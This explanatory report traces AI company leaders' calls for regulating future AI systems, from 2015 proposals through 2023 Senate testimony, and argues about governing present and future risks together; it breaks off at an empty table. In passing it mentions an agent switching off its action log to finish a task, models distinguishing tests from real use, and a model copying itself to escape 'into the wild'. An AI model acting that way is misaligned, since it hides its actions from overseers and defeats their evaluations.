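# Why AI company leaders call for regulation of future AI systems, and the case for governing present and future risks together

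## What the company leaders ask for and the terms of the debate

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, from drafting letters to writing software. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable ones. Several leaders of the American companies have asked governments to regulate AI, mainly systems more capable than the ones they now sell. They want outside experts to test new models. Some also want governments to be able to block dangerous models or limit how fast AI's abilities grow.

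Companies seldom ask for regulation. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) remarks that most businesses have fought limits on competition since capitalism began, and firms that do accept regulation are usually responding to problems with products already on sale. OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, asked in May 2023 for oversight of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best human experts in most fields), which nobody had built. On 30 November 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all called for limits within hours of one another. These firms are also fierce rivals. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest laboratories set aside years of feuds to endorse slower development within nine hours on a Saturday in September 2026.

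The people concerned are few:

- Sam Altman, chief executive, and Greg Brockman, president, are co-founders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.
- Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.
- Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind and chairs it; he gave up the post of chief executive in August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, and is chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet.
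- Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, heads Microsoft's AI business.
- Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left it, and later started the competing developer xAI.

By July 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan. In *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) found that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role. Amodei also asks for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

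### Harms, risks and thresholds

Present harm is damage that AI systems in use already cause, such as biased decisions, fraud, surveillance or faulty advice. Much of it is undisputed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, lists scams, blackmail and sexual images made without the subject's consent among the well-documented misuses. It adds that nobody has good data on how common these are. Future-capability risk is the danger people expect from systems more capable than today's. The most extreme case is loss of human control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

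A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may now be ordinary, so a law that applies to "frontier models" covers different products each year.

Lawmakers who want to single out such models can draw two kinds of line. One is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. Engineers count this computation in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. The threshold is easy to apply because developers can estimate the total before training starts, but computation is only a rough indicator of danger. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers, and a threshold on training does not account for that gain.

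A capability threshold is a tested level of ability, such as being able to give real help with making a biological weapon, above which a rule applies. This comes closer to what people fear. But it depends on tests, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. A series of thresholds also doesn't set an upper limit on ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. In a commentary of the same title, Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education technology, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

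The two lines can also work in sequence. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that a qualified outside tester evaluate any model above a compute threshold, and that the government have the power to block a model if the results show unacceptable risk. The compute threshold then determines only which models must be tested. A duty like this, which is set in advance and takes effect only when a stated capability or event appears, is called a conditional rule, or if-then commitment.

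### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Writers on AI policy long called present harms "near-term" and the dangers of advanced AI "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) showed that these labels mix four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects are felt, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. An issue that is near-term in one sense is often long-term in another. For example, a biased algorithm already in use could entrench inequality for generations.

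This confusion has led people to argue about different questions. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument had never assumed that it would come soon. They actually disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and could achieve anything.

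By 2026, calling the risks of future systems "long-term" had also become misleading in practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's fear and may prove wrong, but a danger expected that soon is hardly long-term, even though no system on the market can yet cause it. Sorting risks by whether existing systems can cause them avoids this problem, though risks still move from one category to the other as systems become more capable. In his June essay, Amodei treats serious AI-driven cyberattack as a risk that had arrived that spring with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, and puts biological risks next.

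### Slow law and late knowledge

Regulatory lag is the time between a danger becoming visible and a rule against it taking effect. Legislators have to notice the problem, draft a text, negotiate over it and give firms time to comply. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Amodei grants that governments often have good reason to move slowly, since they hold grave powers and should not use them hastily. But he warns that AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in the several years the US Congress can take to act.

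A quicker legislature would shorten the lag but do little about a second difficulty, which David Collingridge of the University of Aston in England described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easy to steer only before its effects are known. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the failure of early management to a lack of knowledge and the failure of late management to a lack of control.

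The car is a good example. Americans had registered about 8,000 motor vehicles in 1900 and almost 500,000 by 1910. In 1900 a legislature could have shaped nearly everything about the car, but it could not have foreseen smog, suburbs or the number of deaths. Mandatory federal safety standards for new cars followed a 1966 act, when Americans had already built whole cities around driving. Late control was still worth having, and deaths per mile fell steeply in the decades after, but the layout of the cities was much harder to change.

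Amodei applies the dilemma to the AI of 2023 and 2024. Anthropic thought it was clear that AI might one day help to make biological weapons, but did not know what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. He argues that binding laws written then ran a high risk of creating pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. So Anthropic backed disclosure laws, which require developers to publish safety plans and test results and to report incidents, but do not let the government block a model.

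Collingridge's remedy for the dilemma, in the 1980 book, was to prefer decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong. This remedy has received less attention than the dilemma, and Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that scholars cite Collingridge more than they engage with his ideas. A reporting duty with a review date fits the remedy fairly well, but a large licensing agency fits it less well because agencies are hard to close.

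### The argument for acting now

No single author sets out the case in exactly this form, but its parts recur in the leaders' essays and in the academic literature:

1. AI capabilities grow faster than legislatures make law.
2. Some of the harms that stronger systems could cause cannot be undone.
3. Nobody can say in advance when the dangerous capabilities will arrive.
4. The institutions that governments build for present harms, such as audits, incident reports and skilled regulators, are also ones they will need for stronger systems.
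5. So governments should govern present harms and future-capability risks together, starting now.

The first premise has the best evidence behind it, but it can count against the leaders' case as well as for it. If the technology changes while legislators are still drafting, the finished law may fit a product that no longer exists. A commentary in Lawfare, a site on law and security, criticizes American bills that treat AI as static because their definitions may not cover future models.

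In this argument, AI differs from the car because some of its harms are irreversible. If every harm were like a bank fraud, which a court can at least partly put right, governments could wait, learn and compensate the victims. But the deliberate release of a pathogen cannot be put right in this way, and a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers anyone may download, after publishing it. The premise requires only that some harms be irreversible, and most present harms are not.

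Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that progress to 2030 could level off, continue at its recent speed or accelerate dramatically. Models also develop some abilities in training that nobody predicted. Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months is compatible with the third premise, because he offers it as a worry, with a range, and the premise requires only that nobody can rule out an early arrival. Together, the three premises support the main argument that if a government waits for proof, the proof may arrive at the same time as the disaster, and the government would still need years to draft rules.

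The case for handling present and future dangers together rests on the fourth premise, which has the least direct evidence. Some capabilities do overlap. An office that collects incident reports and has learned to investigate faulty medical advice has staff who understand the models, legal powers to demand records and regular contact with the developers, all of which would be useful if a model began to evade its operators. Other skills transfer badly, since knowing about discrimination in hiring doesn't make someone an expert on pathogens. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) suggests a looser arrangement, in which a government assigns different concerns to different departments and builds on the agencies it already has.

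Even if all four premises are true, they do not settle how strict the rules should be. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting can leave society exposed. Someone can accept the whole argument and still want only a disclosure rule for now, as Amodei did until 2026. He now wants mandatory testing and reserves harsher measures for a time when AI is more like weaponizable nuclear material than like aeroplanes.

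### Three separate claims

People on both sides of the debate often treat three claims as one, though a person can accept any of them without the others. The anticipation claim is that rules should anticipate stronger systems. The joint-governance claim is that governments should handle present and future risks through the same laws and institutions. The targeting claim is that strict rules should apply only to the most capable models.

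Someone could accept anticipation alone by writing rules for next year's models, applying them to models of every size, and assigning them to an agency that deals only with catastrophes. Amodei's June proposal partly fits this description. It covers future models, but it limits the power to block a model to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, so the new testers would have no authority over biased hiring software.

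Joint governance without the other two would mean a single regulator for every harm from AI, which would impose the same duties on a start-up as on a large company and add rules only after there is evidence of damage. Supporters of joint governance also don't need to share a philosophy. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) argues that people who worry about present harms and people who worry about advanced AI can back the same policies for different reasons.

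A legislator who feared only the cyberattacks that today's best models make possible could support targeting, regulating those few models strictly and leaving later systems to later legislatures. Amodei favours targeting partly to protect small firms. The Lawfare commentary notes that he has repeatedly said he wants lighter rules for companies that do not operate at the frontier. Some who share his concern about future systems disagree with him about targeting. VandeHei and Allen report that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards.

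The claims need different evidence. Proof that the largest models are the most dangerous would support aiming regulation at them, but would not settle whether one agency should deal with both pathogens and hiring software.

Opponents raise three main objections. The first, the distraction objection, is that attention to risks from future capabilities reduces action on present harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) finds this view in a *Nature* editorial of the same year and rejects it, asking why people should not care about both. The second is that rules written too early will burden developers and miss the real danger, an objection the Collingridge dilemma supports. The third is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that cover them to their own advantage. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, says that Amodei's plan would impose fixed costs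 that big laboratories can absorb but start-ups cannot.

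## 2015 to 2022: early proposals to treat present and future risks together

Sam Altman asked governments to regulate AI while he was running Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the request to the first week of March, nine months before he co-founded OpenAI. He made it in a two-part blog post about "superhuman machine intelligence", his name for superintelligence. *Machine intelligence, part 1* calls developing it probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear, but unlikely to kill everyone.

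In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman wrote that superhuman machines were probably decades away, which, along with the pressing problems of the day, helped explain why so few people were discussing what to do about them. He still wanted the US government, and every other government, to start regulating them. He generally believed that governments regulate technology too much, but he made an exception where human survival was in question. He wanted the rules to cover deliberate misuse, such as an attack on financial markets or air traffic control, as well as accidents in which a machine acts unpredictably.

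Altman admitted that his suggestions were loose. A new agency would watch for groups building a superhuman machine or already getting help from one. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how. Beyond some checkpoint, the law could confine development to computers with no network connection and require a human to approve each step when software improved itself. The first superhuman machine would have to operate under a rule against harming humanity, though nobody knew how to write such a rule. Altman also wanted generous funding for groups that complied, and a long-term plan for living with the machines.

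Altman doubted that the safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors. The demonstrations to regulators hold up best today, since they are a rough version of the outside testing that Dario Amodei wanted to make compulsory in 2026. Amodei read drafts of both parts, and Altman singled him out in the acknowledgments.

Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, made a similar request to US state governors on 15 July 2017. His main argument, transcribed in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, started from how regulation usually develops: bad things happen, the public protests, and after many years a government sets up an agency despite opposition from the companies. He said this had been tolerable for cars, aircraft, drugs and food because their failures hurt some people but not society as a whole. He believed AI could endanger civilization, so a government that waited for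 the harm would act too late.

Musk also argued that no company could slow down alone, because its shareholders would ask why a rival was moving faster, and that only a regulator could make every team pause at once (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face as a Civilization'*). The danger he described in most detail was an AI system starting a war with fake news, spoofed email accounts and false press releases, all of which people were already using in 2017.

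Musk offered the governors little evidence beyond his own access to advanced systems. According to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*, some politicians at the meeting doubted whether it was wise to regulate a technology still in development. Musk answered that government should first gain "insight" into the state of research, a much milder request than a pause.

Altman and Musk both argued that rules should account for stronger future systems. Neither asked for the same institutions to deal with present harms too. Musk mentioned job losses, but told the governors he wasn't sure what to do about them. The idea of governing present and future risks together came from academics, who were trying to end a dispute in their own field.

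### Presentists and futurists

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, calls the two sides presentists, who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and futurists, who want it to go to AI that could transform the world. Baum traces the split to the early history of the field, when some of the first AI researchers predicted that human-level machines would arrive soon. After those predictions failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems and came to regard talk of thinking machines as an embarrassment. In the 2010s, machine learning improved quickly, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the old predictions back into serious discussion.

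Presentists thought the futurists were speculating. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research objected that fears of superintelligence distracted people from discrimination that machine-learning systems were already causing. Conn (2016), in *Transcript: Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, recalled watching four White House symposia on AI that summer, at which researchers repeatedly stood up to insist that the talks cover only short-term issues.

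Many futurists thought present problems were small. They reasoned that if every life counts equally, and far more people may live in the future than are alive now, then whatever changes the long-run course of civilization matters most. Baum admits that this can seem harsh, because it implies that racial bias in criminal sentencing, one of Crawford's examples, deserves less attention unless it has lasting effects. He also finds it ironic that the futurists' position rests on the same principle of equality that makes people object to racial bias.

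Baum reports that Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, considered the distinction between near-term and long-term unnecessary for work on preventing AI systems from causing unintended harm. Amodei co-wrote a 2016 paper on the subject, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, jefftk (2017) summarizes Amodei's view that the research most valuable for safety also helps to solve problems today. Baum (2016) had given an example in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Society may want to stop a military drone that targets terrorists from killing civilians, and may one day want to stop a superintelligence that trades shares from attacking people. In both cases engineers have to prevent a machine from doing damage while it pursues another goal.

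### From shared research to shared policy

A technical method that works on both drones and superintelligence does not settle what laws a legislature should pass. In a 2018 paper, Baum tried to extend the idea of addressing both together to policy. He proposed that the field divide over the purpose of building AI, rather than over whether to focus on present or future AI. People who build AI for its intellectual interest would be on one side, and people who build it to benefit society on the other. Presentists and futurists who cared about society could then work together on professional norms, technical research and law.

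His argument about law is an early version of the claim that institutions built for present harms will also serve for future ones. He argued that work on near-term rules teaches lawyers how AI functions and creates government jobs for people with technical training, both of which would be useful later. He acknowledged that private-sector salaries would make such people hard to recruit. He also took up a suggestion that laws which have to last should be phrased in general terms, such as a duty to choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society. Such a duty would survive any change in technology, but it is hard to see how a court would enforce it.

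Presentists also had some reason to be wary of the bargain. Baum recommended emphasizing near-term issues partly because researchers and politicians found them easier to accept, and he expected that some of the people who joined would later come to care about the far future. Someone who worked on sentencing software could reasonably see this as an attempt to recruit them to far-future concerns.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a two-page comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) of the University of Cambridge argued that people focused on AI's present problems and people focused on its future risks each had something the other needed. They argued that policies, research directions and collaborations formed around present problems could strongly affect how advanced AI turns out, so people worried about the future should care about them. People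 working on privacy or bias could in turn use the other group's practice in forecasting and contingency planning.

Prunkl and Whittlestone doubted that there were two camps to bridge. Each of the four dimensions they separated is a scale and not a pair of boxes, and an issue can sit at the near end of one and the long end of another:

- **Capabilities** (how advanced the AI is): Apps that collect large amounts of data are already changing what people expect to keep private. The capability is near, but the change in expectations could take decades to work itself out, so the impact is long.
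- **Impacts** (how soon people feel the effects): If trading programs reacted to one another and set off a market crash, people would feel it within the hour. But nobody can say how likely such a crash is, which puts it towards the long end on certainty.
- **Certainty** (how well people understand the issue): Fake online personas that run on language models need no great advance in AI, so they are near on capabilities. Their effect on democracy over many years is much more speculative.
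- **Extremity** (how large the harm is): Cambridge Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* warns that accidents with machine learning in critical infrastructure could cost a huge number of lives. Such an accident would be extreme, yet it could involve systems of a kind that people already use.

How certain a risk is and how extreme its effects could be have little to do with when it might occur. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that certainty and extremity describe people's motives, and that the tension between them may be the main cause of the divide. They conflict because the worst outcomes tend to be the ones people understand least. In his remark about Mars, Ng was complaining that the risks are too uncertain, while a futurist who answers that the stakes are enormous is talking about extremity, so neither is likely to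 persuade the other.

Separating the scales also showed that researchers had focused on the present and the far future and neglected what AI might do in 5 to 10 years. The Cambridge initiative suggests looking 5 to 15 years ahead, because effects in that period are close enough to predict from current research but not yet entrenched. This partly avoids the Collingridge dilemma, but it works only if AI progress is slow enough for a 15-year outlook to be useful.

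Even with clearer terms, people who believe that the worst-off should come first still disagree with those who believe that everyone who will ever live counts equally. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas therefore looked for a way to act without settling that disagreement.

Stix and Maas took the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from constitutional law. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, while disagreeing about fundamental principles. For example, drivers with opposed moral philosophies can support the same speed limit. When people disagree about an abstract principle, they turn to something more specific. Stix and Maas think this method suits cases where a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon, and that AI policy meets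 both conditions.

Stix and Maas support this with examples from other technologies. In 1975 biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. A group of technical and social scientists with a common position on missile defence helped to prepare the 1972 treaty that limited it. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled publicly in 2003, which reduced their field to a caricature. They also missed a chance to influence policy, and Stix and Maas say the quarrel "may have" contributed. These three cases make it plausible that a united community has more influence, but they cannot establish it.

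Stix and Maas also describe the method's weaknesses. An agreement that leaves the reasons open can break down without warning when a new question arises, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. If the parties agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", they appear to have reached consensus but have not set a rule. Stix and Maas therefore advise staying close to concrete measures.

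### One reporting duty, two justifications

A duty to report AI incidents is concrete enough to try the method on. A law could require every company that develops or operates an AI system to notify a public office within 15 days if the system has contributed to serious harm, or has acted against its operator's instructions in a way that could have caused such harm.

The case from present harm need not assume that AI will improve. For example, several hospitals might use the same AI model to sort patients by urgency, and the model might underrate chest pain in women. Each hospital sees one or two bad outcomes and attributes them to chance. The office receives 18 reports from 11 hospitals, notices that they all name the same model, and warns every other hospital that uses it. Injured patients also gain a record they can take to court.

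Someone who fears loss of control would start from a different event, such as a programming agent switching off the log of its actions when told to finish a task. Nobody is hurt, and the company repairs the fault in an afternoon. One such report means little, but a series collected over several generations of models could show whether this behaviour becomes more common or harder to detect as models grow more capable. Such a record is valuable because it does not depend on anyone's forecast.

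Supporters of either argument can vote for the same clause, and most of their differences over the drafting are manageable. One group cares more about harm and the other about near misses, so the law can require reports of both, though this means more paperwork. The first group will want the reports made public for victims and journalists. The second may want some details kept secret, in case an account of how a model escaped its controls helps someone repeat it. A public summary with a confidential annex would probably satisfy both.

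The scope of the duty needs more care. If the legislature limits the duty to developers of frontier models, it may well exclude the company that supplies the hospitals, and the first group would then lose its main reason for supporting the law.

### Where the camps want different things

Stix and Maas thought norms about publishing AI research could be common ground, since some people worry about criminals and misinformation while others worry about the open development of advanced AI. Both groups can support modest measures, such as asking developers to test a model before release, document it, or release it in stages, but limits on open-weight models are much harder to agree on.

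Agreement between the two camps breaks down over whether a developer may publish a model at all. People who fear future capabilities often want to keep the most dangerous models off the internet, because publication is permanent. Many who study present harms worry more about a few companies controlling a technology that everyone depends on, and free downloads are one of the main protections against that. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that research on AI ethics mostly examines open models in terms of accountability, while research on AI safety mostly examines them in terms of misuse. The paper identifies the main disagreement as how much centralized control is justified.

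Leaving the reasons open doesn't help here, because the two sides disagree about the outcome as well as the reasons. They also can't adopt a stopgap and revisit it later, at least if the stopgap permits publication. A temporary ban is easier to reverse than publication, which gives one side an advantage in any compromise presented as provisional.

A fixed budget causes similar trouble. If an office has 100 inspectors, both camps might agree that 40 should investigate incidents of every kind. The other 60 can audit hiring software for discrimination or test whether models could help someone make biological weapons, but more time on one task leaves less for the other. The camps could still agree on a procedure, such as equal shares with a review every two years, without agreeing on why. The method can't settle whether equal shares are right, because that depends on how much weight a rare catastrophe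 should carry against a common injury, which is the question they had agreed to leave open.

### How wide the divide is

In 2025, Roytburg and Miller measured the split between AI safety and AI ethics research in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected more than 102,000 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model, in that order, to filter out papers unrelated to AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and the remaining 9.5% as mixed. Then they mapped who had written papers with whom.

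They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, significantly more than in comparison networks with randomly shuffled labels or randomly rewired links. Chains of five or fewer co-authorship links connected only 16.9% of pairs of people from different camps, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks.

Roytburg and Miller go further and describe the links between the safety and ethics camps as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors carry 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two. But the share was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from how co-authorship works in general, with a few prolific people linking many others. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the top group's share to zero in both the real and the shuffled network. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had a record that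 mixed safety and ethics, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate communities.

Co-authorship also says nothing about whether people read one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the papers themselves. They gathered 1,775 ethics papers from the two main conferences in that field and 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, rated how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The ratings sorted the papers into four groups:

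| Group | What the papers do | Number or share |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Hardly engage with the other field | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Bring in both fields' concerns without examining the tensions | 72 papers |
| Critical bridging | Engage with the disagreements and look for shared problems | 59 papers |
| Radical confrontation | Reject the other field's approach | 32 papers |

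Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions, but their scoring cannot detect a refusal. It groups a paper on a new fairness measure that never mentions loss of control with one whose author despises the subject. Most of the 95.4% of papers scored as disengaged were probably written by specialists keeping to their own topic. Fewer than 1% of papers were openly hostile, though ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to show hostility.

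The ratings are reasonably reliable but not independent. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand, and their agreement was modest at first, with scores of 0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The scores rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their own ratings.

The ethics and safety papers that engaged with the other field had a good deal in common. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted their contents into 15 themes and found that the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they took up any of them. Researchers in both fields doubt that current tests establish what developers claim, and see technical safeguards as insufficient on their own. The theme of public oversight, which includes auditing and incident reporting, was less evenly spread, appearing in 13 of these 38 safety papers but only 1 of the 21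 ethics papers. A reporting duty may be easy to justify from both sides, but few ethics researchers have yet helped make that case.

Both studies describe researchers, and legislators may divide along different lines or not at all. Roytburg and Miller believe the split carries over into policy, but their main evidence is two documents, an international report on AI safety with little on bias and a UNESCO recommendation on ethics with little on catastrophe. Some campaigners are already concerned about both present and future risks. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch works mainly on harms that are present or close, but writes in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously too. The group objects to the outsized attention superintelligence receives while highly capable models already need urgent governance.

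## 2023: company leaders ask for rules on systems not yet built

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023. Legislators could now try an advanced system themselves, whereas they had to take the abilities of such systems largely on trust when Altman and Musk made their earlier requests. Most of their worries were about the present. Fortune (2023) listed falsehoods, copyright violations and lost jobs among the concerns that brought Altman and other technology executives to the White House in early May. US agencies promised to act against AI products that broke existing civil rights and consumer protection laws, but Congress showed no immediate sign of writing sweeping new laws.

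Over the next three months, the company leaders asked for controls on models that nobody had built yet, which enforcing existing laws could not provide.

### Altman asks the Senate for a licensing agency

The US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) is the official record of the 16 May 2023 hearing at which Altman testified. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, opened the hearing by demonstrating a present harm. He played a recorded speech that ChatGPT had written and voice-cloning software had read in an imitation of his voice.

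When senators asked what rules he would write, Altman said he would start with a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. He did not want to run it, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. He also wanted safety standards, in the form of tests that a model must pass before release. His main example, SecurityWeek reported, concerned a model able to copy itself and escape "into the wild". Finally, he wanted experts independent of both the company and the agency to audit whether a model met the standards. Without agreed tests and outside auditors, the agency would have to rely on what applicants said about their own models.

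Altman's written testimony was more cautious. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a crucial threshold of capabilities. With registration, a government would know that a model exists, while with licensing it could refuse permission. Altman did not say where the threshold lay or whether GPT-4 was above it. He wanted experts from many fields to keep updating the standards, and he wanted licensing to work internationally.

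Altman's written testimony discusses present harms at some length, including threats to privacy, danger to children, false answers and disinformation. He asked for laws to deal with future systems, but for these harms he mostly described what OpenAI was already doing. The company had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and by its own measurements the model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for prohibited content. On job losses, he mentioned modernizing unemployment insurance but added that OpenAI did not aim to shape such policies directly.

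In practice the split might have been less sharp. Outside experts had tested GPT-4 for hateful content and disinformation as well as help with weapons, and a licensing agency could have required the same range of tests. By May 2025, however, Altman was telling senators that the US needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported.

### An inspectorate for superintelligence

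Six days after the hearing, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, set out a longer-range plan in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought that within ten years AI systems could conceivably exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They argued that governments could not simply react to events, because such systems might threaten human existence.

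Altman and his colleagues wanted the leading developers to coordinate, and described two ways to do it. Major governments could create a single project that many existing efforts would join, or developers could agree to limit how much frontier AI capability grew each year, with a new organization to back the agreement. The second option is an early form of pacing. They proposed no figure for the limit and no way to measure it, which is a serious omission because capability has no agreed unit.

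The new organization would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It could inspect the systems of any AI effort above a threshold of capability or computing resources, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. Companies could first adopt some of these measures voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. The agency would concentrate on existential risk and let each country decide matters such as what an AI may say.

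The comparison with nuclear inspection is reasonable for training, which needs large numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. OpenAI's leaders hoped that tracking both would make the scheme workable. The comparison fits less well after training, because a trained model is a file that someone can copy, unlike uranium. OpenAI's leaders also wanted the AI agency to be able to restrict deployment, which would make it stronger than the IAEA. The IAEA reports violations to governments and the United Nations but cannot itself shut a plant.

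The post puts present and future together in one sentence, which says "We must mitigate the risks of today's AI technology too" and adds that superintelligence will need special treatment. It proposes an agency, a threshold and a set of powers for superintelligence but nothing for today's systems, although the word "too" suggests two duties of similar weight. It describes the risks of today's systems as comparable to those of other internet technologies and says that "society's likely approaches" to them seem appropriate, without specifying those approaches. The comparison was not very reassuring in 2023, when the US still had no comprehensive federal privacy law after decades of commercial internet use.

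OpenAI's leaders also wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below a significant capability threshold without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". Existing law would still have applied, so an employer who used a biased model to reject applicants would still have been liable for discrimination. But audits are one of the main ways to discover such bias, since a rejected applicant seldom knows how the software treated everyone else. OpenAI's leaders argued that applying similar standards to much weaker technology would "water down the focus" on the most dangerous systems. Their plan therefore accepts that rules should anticipate stronger systems and target the most capable ones, but rejects governing present and future risks through the same institution. Meanwhile, OpenAI was lobbying in Brussels to lighten parts of the European Union's AI Act, which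 covered existing systems.

### The statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories.

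The company heads who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, along with Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which makes image generators.

Microsoft's chief technology officer also signed, but no leader of Meta did, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

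The statement contains no proposal for a law, agency or test. The Center kept it short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and because it wanted those who shared the concern to know how many others did. It achieved this, but committed the signatories to very little. A signatory could support a licensing agency, a ban on open-weight models or only more research. Stix and Maas had warned about this kind of agreement, where the parties agree on a phrase but not on measures.

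Critics soon objected that the statement drew attention away from people AI was already harming. The accompanying press release had partly addressed this concern by calling it "crucial" to address the negative impacts already felt across the world. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, named malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks. Most readers saw only the one-sentence statement, which mentions none of this.

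### Amodei sorts risks by date

Amodei gave the Senate a more detailed argument on 25 July, beginning with the speed of progress. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of the chips and the efficiency of the training methods. He said the number of chips was growing by two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these figures give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or between about 30-fold in two years and 8,000-fold in three. The calculation supports his advice to write policy for the technology of two to three years ahead, but it cannot be used to predict when a particular danger will arise, because a model trained with 30 times the resources is not 30 times better at biology.

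He then sorted the risks by how soon they might arrive:

| Category | When | Risks |
|---|---|---|
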